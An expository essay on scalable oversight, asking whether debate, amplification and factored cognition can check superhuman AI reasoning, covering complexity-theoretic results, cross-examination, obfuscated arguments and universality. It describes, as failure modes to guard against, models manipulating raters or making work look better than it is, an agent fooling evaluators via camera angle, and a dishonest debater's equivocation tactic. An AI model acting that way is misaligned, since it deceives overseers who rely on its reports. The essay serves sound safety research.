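# Can debate and task decomposition work if superhuman reasoning does not fit human concepts?

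## What debate and task decomposition ask of a human judge

Debate and amplification are proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human, or a model of one, picks the winner. In amplification, a human splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a model learns to imitate the whole process. Both methods assume that a system can argue for whatever it knows using claims a human can judge. This assumption is much more plausible for a system that thinks roughly as people do than for one that has surpassed its supervisors and may reason with concepts they lack.

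Such methods are needed because a machine learning system improves only if something scores its attempts. In Go the rules provide the score, and a person can score the labelling of photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can do the work or judge how well a machine did it. An economic policy could be scored by how the economy grew over the following years, but learning from such delayed scores would be very slow. The usual alternative is to score something easier to measure that tends to go along with the real goal, such as whether users report that they are satisfied. A system trained hard enough to increase reported satisfaction may learn to make its work look better than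 it is, or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

When a human cannot understand an answer, their opinion of it is only a stand-in for its quality. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying her by how good her answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. They also cite a case from OpenAI's work in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a system that writes a long report on public policy or on an experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot reward a better report over a worse one.

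The supervisor wants to know what the system knows. Barnes and Christiano give an example in *Debate update*. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also report those consequences, so that a person who dislikes them can train the model away from such plans. This aim does not cover things the system itself does not know. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021) that debate will not help if a robot walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are.

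### Splitting a question among copies of a person

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, introduces the basic idea with a thought experiment. In fifteen minutes at a computer, you can answer many questions that need fact-finding or arithmetic, but none from a branch of physics you have never heard of. You could answer more if you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during that time. Each copy would also have fifteen minutes by its own clock, but would run so fast that its answer came back at once. If each copy had 100 copies of its own, these two layers would give you 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thought within your fifteen minutes. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for mechanisms like this one, in which sophisticated reasoning comes from many small and mostly independent tasks, done by people who do not know the big picture.

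If the layers go on without limit, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of humans, each of whom may pass subquestions to further copies of the same arrangement. Barnes explained it to Filan with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. The person at the top asks one copy which climates she likes, another what the flights cost, and another whether her passport is ready, and each of them may ask further copies. Nobody could build this, but it serves as a definition of a good answer, which is roughly what a person would say given vastly more time and help. The case for trusting it is that everyone in the tree is a human trying to answer well.

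Amplification is a way to get near HCH by training. Call the human H and the model X. The procedure of Christiano and colleagues runs four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question, asks X a subquestion, reads X's answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the records of these sessions to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks, and how H puts the replies together.
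3. H′ takes H's place and, with X as its assistant, answers many more questions than a person would have time for.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, in one go.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H can answer only the questions H could answer alone. X learns to answer these easy questions. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder ones, which X also learns to answer, and the process repeats. The team of H and several copies of X only has to do slightly better than X alone. For example, if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one copy, X can still learn from them.

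The experiments in the 2018 paper show the mechanism in its simplest form. In one task, the question is where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied 13 times. H asks X where the item is after six shuffles, then asks where an item starting from that position is after six more, and finally looks up where the last shuffle moves it. Both subquestions are easier than the original. Christiano and colleagues ran five toy tasks of this kind, with a hand-written program in the role of H. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

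A program did the splitting, so the result is not evidence about whether people can split up the questions they care about, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They base their optimism on an analogy with human organisations, which often do better than any one member, and on a plausible but only sketched example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. The comparison is split into usefulness, cost and risk, cost is split into construction, maintenance and disruption, and a human weighs the results.

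Once X has learned to give the final answers, training discards the tree of subquestions. The human-sized steps shape the answers X learns to give, but X may well reach those answers in a different way, including by heuristics that treat a problem as a whole.

### One path through the argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), came to the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Two agents, usually copies of one model, each answer a question, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. The agents are trained on verdicts from many such debates, most of them given by a model that imitates the human judge. After training, the agent's opening answer can be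 used without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues also illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes and Bob wins. The judge never sees a full comparison of beaches, temperatures and fares. The right answer rests on an *argument tree*: a conclusion, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on, down to *leaf claims* that a human can judge directly. The tree is far too big to read, so the debaters take the judge down a single path. If both debaters are strong, the way that path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

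Debate depends on both debaters being strong. Barnes told Filan that a win in one debate gives the judge little information unless the loser raised all the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The two methods differ in who has to come up with the useful subquestions. In basic amplification, the human (or a model that imitates the human) has to do it, so finding the best of a thousand destinations means organising something like a knockout tournament. In debate, this falls to the opponent: Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the judge compares the two. Debate can therefore work even when no human could think of the right question, but the judge must still be able to recognise the right answer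 to the final subquestion.

### A dispute over a code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to work that AI systems now do: writing a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program). Having an expert read every pull request carefully during training would defeat the purpose, so one debater writes the code and the other reviews it.

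The reviewer first claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input, so the judge can ignore the rest of the change. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step on that input and arriving at the correct value. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, where the code calls a function from a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coder assumed. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version of the library from the one in production, the live system where the code will run.

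The debate stops here because the judge can look up which version is in production. If it is not the documented one, the coder's defence fails and the reviewer wins. Otherwise the reviewer loses, because their whole case depended on that objection. Either way, the judge has only had to read a few short statements and check one fact.

The judge has not read most of the pull request. If the coder wins, the judge's only reason to trust the unread part is that the reviewer was good at finding faults and could have won the debate with any fault, yet raised nothing better than a dispute about a library version. This reasoning fails if the code contains a fault that the reviewer could not find. It also fails if the reviewer knew of a fault but could not reduce it to something as easy to check as a version number, or could describe it only in terms that meant nothing to the judge.

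### The assumption in three parts

Barnes and Christiano call the shared assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. They find it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has "some long but locally human-understandable argument" for its correctness. "Locally" means that a person can follow each step without holding the whole argument in mind. They regard this as roughly the same as saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer, and they add in a footnote that the argument, or the tree, need not mirror the reasoning that led the model to its answer. The model may have used shortcuts from its training data that no human could make sense of. The hypothesis requires that the same conclusion can also be reached in steps a human can follow.

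The judge has to be able to check the argument for an answer, but need not share the reasoning that first produced it. Similarly, a mathematician can guess a theorem by instinct and then prove it in a quite different way, and a referee can check the proof without sharing the instinct. But this means that a model that has reached an answer through its own reasoning must also find a different argument for it and defend that argument in the debate.

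The assumption can be split into three claims, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. The *existence claim* is that what the model knows can be supported by an argument made of steps a human can judge. The *findability claim* is that when such an argument contains a false step, the debaters can find it with the resources they have. The *shared-concepts claim* is that the model reasons with concepts that a human has or could acquire.

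A concept, here, is a way of grouping or summarising things that lets someone say in a few words, and use in one step, what would otherwise take many words and steps. Displacement is an example from the debates that Barnes and colleagues held on physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. Someone who has the concept can reason that a floating body displaces its own weight of water and that the air weighs next to nothing, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface and the level stays the same. Someone without it would have to work out how the water presses on the ice from every side, before and after. Barnes and Christiano note that experts' concepts generally make arguments much more compact, and that an expert may trust a concept because of long experience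 with it rather than a proof she could show a layperson. Someone who only partly understands a concept can also be misled. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" displaces more water once its trapped air escapes, and use "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with its air, as it suited them. The honest debater found this hard to expose in the few words allowed.

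Of the three claims, existence and shared concepts can hold while findability fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a case in which the pull request fails in some way that both debaters are sure of but neither can trace. A human can check every line, so a long enough inspection would expose the fault, and the concepts are those of ordinary programming. But the reviewer can only insist that something is wrong somewhere. Researchers call this situation an obfuscated argument.

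People can know a fact and understand every concept involved without having an argument for it. Barnes and colleagues found an example when they tried a debate question about a counterintuitive behaviour of the slinky, a toy made of a loose coiled spring. Video shows what the slinky does, and everyone is familiar with springs and gravity, yet neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why it does it. They dropped questions of this type, on the ground that debate need not work where a debater can only report having seen the thing happen. The example is a little weak, because physics presumably does contain an explanation that the team had not found.

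A judge can sometimes check a result without understanding the concepts behind it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a Go novice who cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program, is any good. The novice can have a second copy of AlphaZero reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score. If the original move was bad, a strong opponent can refute it, and the refutation will show in the final score. The novice doesn't need to understand whatever notions of good shape or influence guide the program's play. They give a similar example from mathematics, where a judge who knows no category theory can still check that a conclusion about "free functors" follows from three premises that both debaters accept, by looking at the form of the inference.

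This may not extend far beyond games and proofs, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. Go and logic have exact rules, so the judge can do without the expert's concepts. But people constantly reason with concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, and a judge who lacks such a concept has no mechanical way to check the reasoning. In such cases the existence claim may well depend on the shared-concepts claim, because the only steps short enough to judge are stated in the expert's terms.

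The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows compact summaries and that many kinds of mind, including human minds, converge on the same ones. If it is true, even a system far more capable than humans would reason largely with concepts that humans have or could learn, as the shared-concepts claim requires.

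## The view that any reasoning can be broken into steps a human can judge

The best argument that any reasoning can be broken into steps a human can judge comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Its results on debate show that a weak judge can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone, as long as the reasoning consists of steps the judge can check. A further argument, based on the nature of computation, is that any reasoning a machine does has an equivalent made of such steps.

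### What a weak judge can settle

To model debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in *polynomial time*. This means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is much faster. For a question of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

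P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer on its own. NP, which is almost certainly larger, is the class for which it can check a proposed solution. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on answers that people supply, and NP to rewarding a model for answers that people can check. Debate adds an opponent. If Alice and Bob make one statement each, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever Bob's reply y is. For a question q, this is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further exchange adds another ∃ and ∀, which allows debate to answer harder questions.

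If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, if the system's state at each moment has a short description. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play between the debaters gives the right answer.

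The proof relies on the match between alternating moves and alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers, but counting primes is a clearer example of how a debate can shrink a huge question. In a small case, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice must also say how many primes lie below 8. She says four, which is true, so she is committed to three between 8 and 15. Bob points to that upper half.
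2. Alice says that one prime lies between 8 and 11, which is true again. That leaves two between 12 and 15, and Bob points there.
3. Alice says that there is one among 12 and 13, so she needs another among 14 and 15. Bob points to that pair.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime, so 15 must be. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice can put the error anywhere, but each time she splits the range, it must be in one half or the other. The judge does a few subtractions and tests whether one number is prime. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate needs only 100 splits. A dispute about a long simulation can be narrowed in the same way. Alice gives the state halfway through and the state at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

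Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong, which for large numbers means counting primes over enormous ranges. The theorem allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. They argue that, in theory, the models' ability would set the limit, not the judge's. The theorem's judge is also a program that can be designed for the problem, whereas a human judge cannot be relied on to carry out an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure.

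### Questioning copies of a debater

The trick with "the iceberg" in the physics debates worked because the dishonest debater could wait for an objection before deciding what the phrase meant. Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination* to prevent this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from just after the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know about the later objection, so it can't tailor its answer to fit. Questions and answers may each have up to 200 characters, and the debater may ask several times and choose which answer to show the judge. The dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which lets the honest debater go straight to the flaw, or leave details open, in which case the copies are likely to contradict one another in front of the judge.

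Cross-examination also extends the theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a short set of rules describes a puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ cells, and Alice claims it has a solution. She could never write the solution out, but Bob can ask separate copies of her what particular cells contain. Since the copies cannot confer, they can be sure of agreeing only if they all use one solution fixed beforehand. If that solution breaks a rule somewhere, Bob can show the judge the few cells involved.

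*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks other proposals in the same terms, on the assumption that the complexity class a method reaches under optimal play indicates how far beyond human ability it can go. In the NEXP case, optimal play includes having solved a puzzle with more cells than any computer could store, so a high rank is weak evidence about debates between real models.

### Two computations, one simulating the other

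All of this assumes a problem that already comes in steps the judge can check, and a sceptic can reply that an AI system's reasoning may not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) answers with the *extended Church-Turing thesis*, which says that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. An AI system's reasoning and human judgement are both computations, so a human could do any computation the AI system does with at most a polynomial slowdown. Anyone who accepts the thesis must therefore reject the strongest form of the sceptic's objection, that some machine reasoning has no version a human could judge, however long.

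Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that a polynomial limit on the slowdown may be of little use. For example, n¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial. If the slowdown were that large, a computation that took the AI system 10 steps would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps in human-judgeable form, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone could therefore consistently accept the thesis and still believe that nobody will ever write such an argument down.

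An exponent of 100 is an extreme case. Simulating one ordinary kind of computer on another usually takes roughly the square or cube of the original number of steps. A language model's work can be broken down even more directly, because it consists largely of multiplications and additions, each of which a person can check with a pencil. The record of a single answer might run to many billions of lines, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰.

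This record shows how the model produced its answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model classifies a bridge design as safe. A judge who had checked every multiplication would know that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) produce the answer "safe", but would know nothing about the bridge and could not tell whether those weights were good. A judge can simulate a step without understanding what it contributes to the conclusion, and debate needs leaf claims that bear on the conclusion. An argument about loads and steel would have such claims, but the Church-Turing thesis does not limit how much longer that argument is than the model's own computation, or guarantee that the model could find it.

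One might try to justify a model's weights from the data that shaped them. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a similar case, in which a model learns very efficient heuristics during training, but the argument a human could judge for the same answer is as long as the entire training dataset. The thesis therefore supports the existence claim only in a weak sense. Some chain of checkable steps leads to the model's answer, but it may be too long to write, and the short chain that is easy to obtain may give a human no reason to believe the answer.

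### Writing out every step and checking one

The theory has become much stronger since 2018 for cases where there is an argument that a human can judge and that is not too long. In the original theorem, the honest debater may need to do exponentially more work than any real machine could. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement and gave a precise meaning to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes and the judge does far less, yet the honest debater has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power.

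Their motivating case is a language model that drafts a law or a long contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right and checking a random sample won't do. The protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out the entire computation step by step. Wherever the instructions call for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a human would say.
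2. Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and asks a human at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps does not follow from the entries before it, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself and comparing. If all her steps are right, it doesn't matter which one Bob picks. For a computation of T steps, each debater does on the order of T log T work. The number of questions put to humans does not depend on T.

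Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language: search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, then pool the results statistically and look for reasons the studies differ. Alice carries out the plan and records everything relevant, including the passages that led her to keep or drop each study. Bob then checks her record. If he objects to her dropping a particular study as flawed, human raters judge only that study, and their judgment decides the debate.

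Raters disagree, so Alice predicts a probability, for example that a rater would call the study flawed with probability ¾. If Bob objects, she wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to ¾. If Bob does not object, the two debaters jointly generate a random number that neither can rig, and that number determines whether the computation continues with yes or no as the answer.

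If Alice's probabilities are off by 1/T in each of T steps, each error is too small to catch, but together they can change the final answer. The proof therefore assumes that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers each shift by at most a small amount δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². If K is a fixed number, such as 2, the number of judgements does not depend on the length of the computation. At worst, K is about as large as T, and the protocol would need about T² judgements, which is more than checking every step would take.

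Even a fixed number of human judgements can be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the raters' share has to match Alice's probability to within 1/600, and the judge draws about 20 million human answers on the one disputed study to check this. The constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a tighter analysis would presumably reduce them a good deal. But a handful of raters could never confirm a probability to within 1/600. A single debate also gives only a modest guarantee that Alice wins at least three times in five if she is right and at most two times in five if she is wrong. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable but requires more judgements.

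Alice can propose the plan herself, instead of getting it from the researcher, and justify it step by step. Bob can then attack a step in the justification as well as in the work. During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and only the judge's question goes to real people. Once the system is in use, Bob still checks Alice's work but nobody consults a human, and users trust her output unless he points out a flaw.

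### Why human judgement is a black box

People can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but nobody can write down the procedure they use to decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions in one step. Anyone in the debate may consult it. The oracle can also represent search results, sensor readings and other outside information.

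Many results about checking powerful machines fail when the computation can consult an oracle. The best known is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. It shows that a polynomial-time verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. If this carried over to AI systems with human judges, debate would be unnecessary because one model would be enough.

The interactive-proof result does not carry over to human raters, because its proof turns logic into arithmetic. It replaces "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but they also accept other numbers. The verifier catches a lying prover by testing the formula at a random number such as 17. A human rater can answer a question about a study described by yes-or-no facts, but if some of those facts become 17, the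 question is meaningless and the rater cannot answer it.

A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. The 2018 theorem relativises because its proof uses only the alternation of moves and the judge's final verdict, and it still works if the judge consults an oracle to reach that verdict. In 2025 Irving and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. We can put questions to human judges but have no description of them as a circuit or a formula, so a theorem that needs such a description may not apply to them. Relativising is not sufficient, however, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition but leaves out the intuitions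 of a machine.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept that relativisation matters but doubt that two debaters are the right way to get it. Debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which they think may be unrealistic. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can relativise for every computation, because if the final answer depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. But they show that one prover is enough when the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers, and in one version of the method the number of checks is roughly proportional to 1/ε. They also have a method for oracles with a simple algebraic form.

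Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on one human answer is not worth much. This seems right for a review of a hundred caffeine studies but wrong for a contract, where a single bad clause can ruin the whole and an opponent who points to that clause is useful. Which method is better matters little for the existence claim, because the single-prover method also starts from a computation whose steps a human can judge.

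Because the theorems treat people as an oracle, they also assume that whatever people answer is correct. Irving describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up the evaluation of a large computation. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give a bad answer, and a debate that works perfectly will reproduce it. Some protocols might be robust to some kinds of systematic error, and he would like to see more work on them.

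### How little the judge has to read

One way to measure the work of judging is to count the questions put to humans. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a different measure, the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

Their basic construction uses a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a rule such as "and" or "or". Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the gate, and three more for its output and two inputs. Alice loses if, for example, she wrote that an "and" gate outputs 1 when one of its inputs is 0. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

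The same construction works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would have to run a polynomial-time program over a long debate transcript, Alice can write out that run too, gate by gate, and let Bob dispute a single gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. This class is called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. No judge could do much better when the answer depends on all n bits of the input, because k yes-or-no readings can lead to at most 2ᵏ different places, so the judge needs at least log₂ n readings. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three readings.

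Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a million-bit input requires around 20 readings, regardless of how hard the problem is. But 20 is the minimum, and the number their construction needs depends on the size of the circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, it needs about 43, which is still few for an input of that size.

It is less clear what this means for a person's time. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose circuit everyone knows. A human judge has no circuit diagram for Alice to fill in, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among their open problems. It is also unknown whether debates between real language models show this kind of saving. Bits are also an odd unit for human effort, because checking one logic gate takes a moment, but deciding whether a trial has a clear flaw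 may take an afternoon of reading the paper.

### The argument must be short enough to write out

The judge reads almost nothing because Alice has written everything down. In the caffeine example this is reasonable, since a thorough human reviewer could have produced the same record given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper explicitly requires that the models can write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis could have judged correct, however long that took. They add that very powerful systems may do computations for which no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length exists. This is compatible with the Church-Turing argument, because the transcripts it guarantees may record only how the system computed its answer. The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede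 may be too generous.

Debaters could get around the length limit by using the model's own large steps and breaking down only the one in dispute. Suppose a model reaches its conclusion in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a human, so the full argument has a million steps. Alice could write the 1,000 large steps, let Bob pick one, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. Adding more levels would shorten the argument much further. But Bob has to know which large step to pick, and Brown-Cohen and Irving show that this simple recursion fails when Alice's argument is obfuscated. The 2023 paper leaves open whether some other form of debate could give the honest side an efficient strategy without requiring a transcript short enough for a human to check.

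## The view that some knowledge has no argument a human could check

The theorems about debate cover reasoning that somebody can write out in steps. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people can know things in two broad ways, by reasoning in steps or by generalising from data, as a doctor does who recognises a rash after seeing a thousand others. Neural networks get most of their abilities by generalising from data. If debate and amplification can only check step-by-step reasoning, they may be unable to check much of what a model knows, no matter how much time the judge has.

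### Knowledge that rests on data

A model that generalises from data ends up with *learned heuristics*, which are rules or intuitions it can use but can't justify step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone who has solved many mechanics problems and may know that, for a certain kind, reasoning about energy gives the right answer more often than adding up the forces. This person has no logical argument for the rule, only the experience of trying both methods and finding that one worked better. An opponent can reply that forces work better in his experience, and the judge can't tell which of them to believe.

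In principle, debate can settle this by repeated halving, as in the count of primes, until the dispute is about how the heuristic performed on a single training example. But both debaters would need to know how it performed on every part of the data, and an efficient learner keeps the heuristic but discards the record of its performance. Barnes thought it completely unreasonable to expect debaters to play this game well.

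Translation is a severe case of this problem. Suppose a model has learned a language that none of its supervisors speak, using only text in that language, with no translations. It translates a sentence into English and gives one adverb as "reluctantly". The opposing copy says the word means "slowly". The model bases its choice on thousands of sentences containing the word, and on its understanding of the other words in them, which it learned from thousands more. Each sentence is weak evidence, and none is decisive. Either debater can show the judge ten sentences that seem to fit its translation, but the judge can't read them without relying on the debaters' translations of the other words.

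Human experts are often in the same position. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson could check at every step. People usually deal with this by trusting the expert's track record. That works for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts can be checked the next day, but much less well for someone advising on a policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear.

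### What a human tree would have to match

Christiano had earlier tried to define exactly what supervisors need here, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He asked whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally can't understand them. Roughly, a *universal* system is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself.

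To make sense of "better informed", he first credits the computation, C, with beliefs. Any reasonable method will do. If a chess program plays a surprising move, we can ask what it would have to believe about the position for the move to make sense. If a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows that the number is prime. Then he compares these beliefs with the answers of a question-answering system A, such as a debate or HCH, the imagined tree of humans. A *epistemically dominates* C if

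𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

𝔼 stands for our expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. X is any bounded quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and Φ is any simple fact about what A and C believe. The equation means that we defer to A whatever such fact we learn. If we hear that A predicts 2 millimetres of rain and C predicts 20, we expect 2. If C's prediction would move us towards 20, then C knows something that A has missed.

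No fixed system can dominate everything, so Christiano lets A grow with C, but only a little. He hoped, for example, that an idealised human tree with budget kn would dominate one with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. This matters for safety because if C designs a computer with a back door that would work, a system that dominates C also has the information about the back door.

Under the definition, A can't ignore reasoning it doesn't understand. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. We have good reason to expect the new label to be right, even if nobody knows how the program works. A therefore has to match that label, as well as whatever the program's inner workings imply about the image.

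How hard this is depends on the kind of reasoning. If the program makes deductions from premises such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the humans in the tree can test how well those premises explain the data, accept them, and follow the deductions. If the program instead simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, it contains a great deal of information about them, but none of its variables stands for a person. The tree then has to search for what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule for identifying which arrangements of atoms amount to someone being in the room, or being angry. He hoped that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

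His hardest example is a made-up program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It keeps a large table in which each entry can be read as the probability that two statements about the world are both true, though nothing in the program records which statement each row stands for. The entries have to be consistent. For instance, if statements i and j together imply k, then "i and j" can't be more probable than "i and k". Among all the consistent tables, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and takes its forecast from the top left entry.

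A mathematician could give a kind of argument for why such tables tend to contain accurate beliefs, but Christiano doubted that a universal reasoner could rely on it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer. He also didn't expect every good reasoning strategy to have a clean, understandable argument for it, and he used this program as a stand-in for cases where no such argument exists.

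His proposed solution is for the humans in the tree to notice that the program predicts well, then look for an interpretation of the rows that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why the forecasts come true. If one simple interpretation explains both, they have some reason to believe the rest of the table. He called this discussion pretty speculative, and of all the cases he considered, opaque computations that "just work" worried him most. None of the practical versions of debate or amplification he listed seemed to him plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

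### Ramanujan's continued fraction

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a 2019 forum post, tests the idea on Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results. Many were entirely new to the mathematicians of his time, and nearly all have turned out to be correct. If HCH is universal, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as he did. According to the post, explicit verbal steps are good enough to verify his results but probably could not reproduce the intuitions that led him to them.

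Its main example is a puzzle about a street whose houses are numbered 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. When asked how he did it, he said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to his mind.

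The leap is less mysterious than it sounds. The condition on the houses simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. If we write m for 2n + 1 and y for 2x, it becomes m² − 2y² = 1, a Pell equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The continued fraction for √2 gives all the solutions, with m/y equal to 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range. An experienced mathematician can see the reduction to Pell's equation in about a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work.

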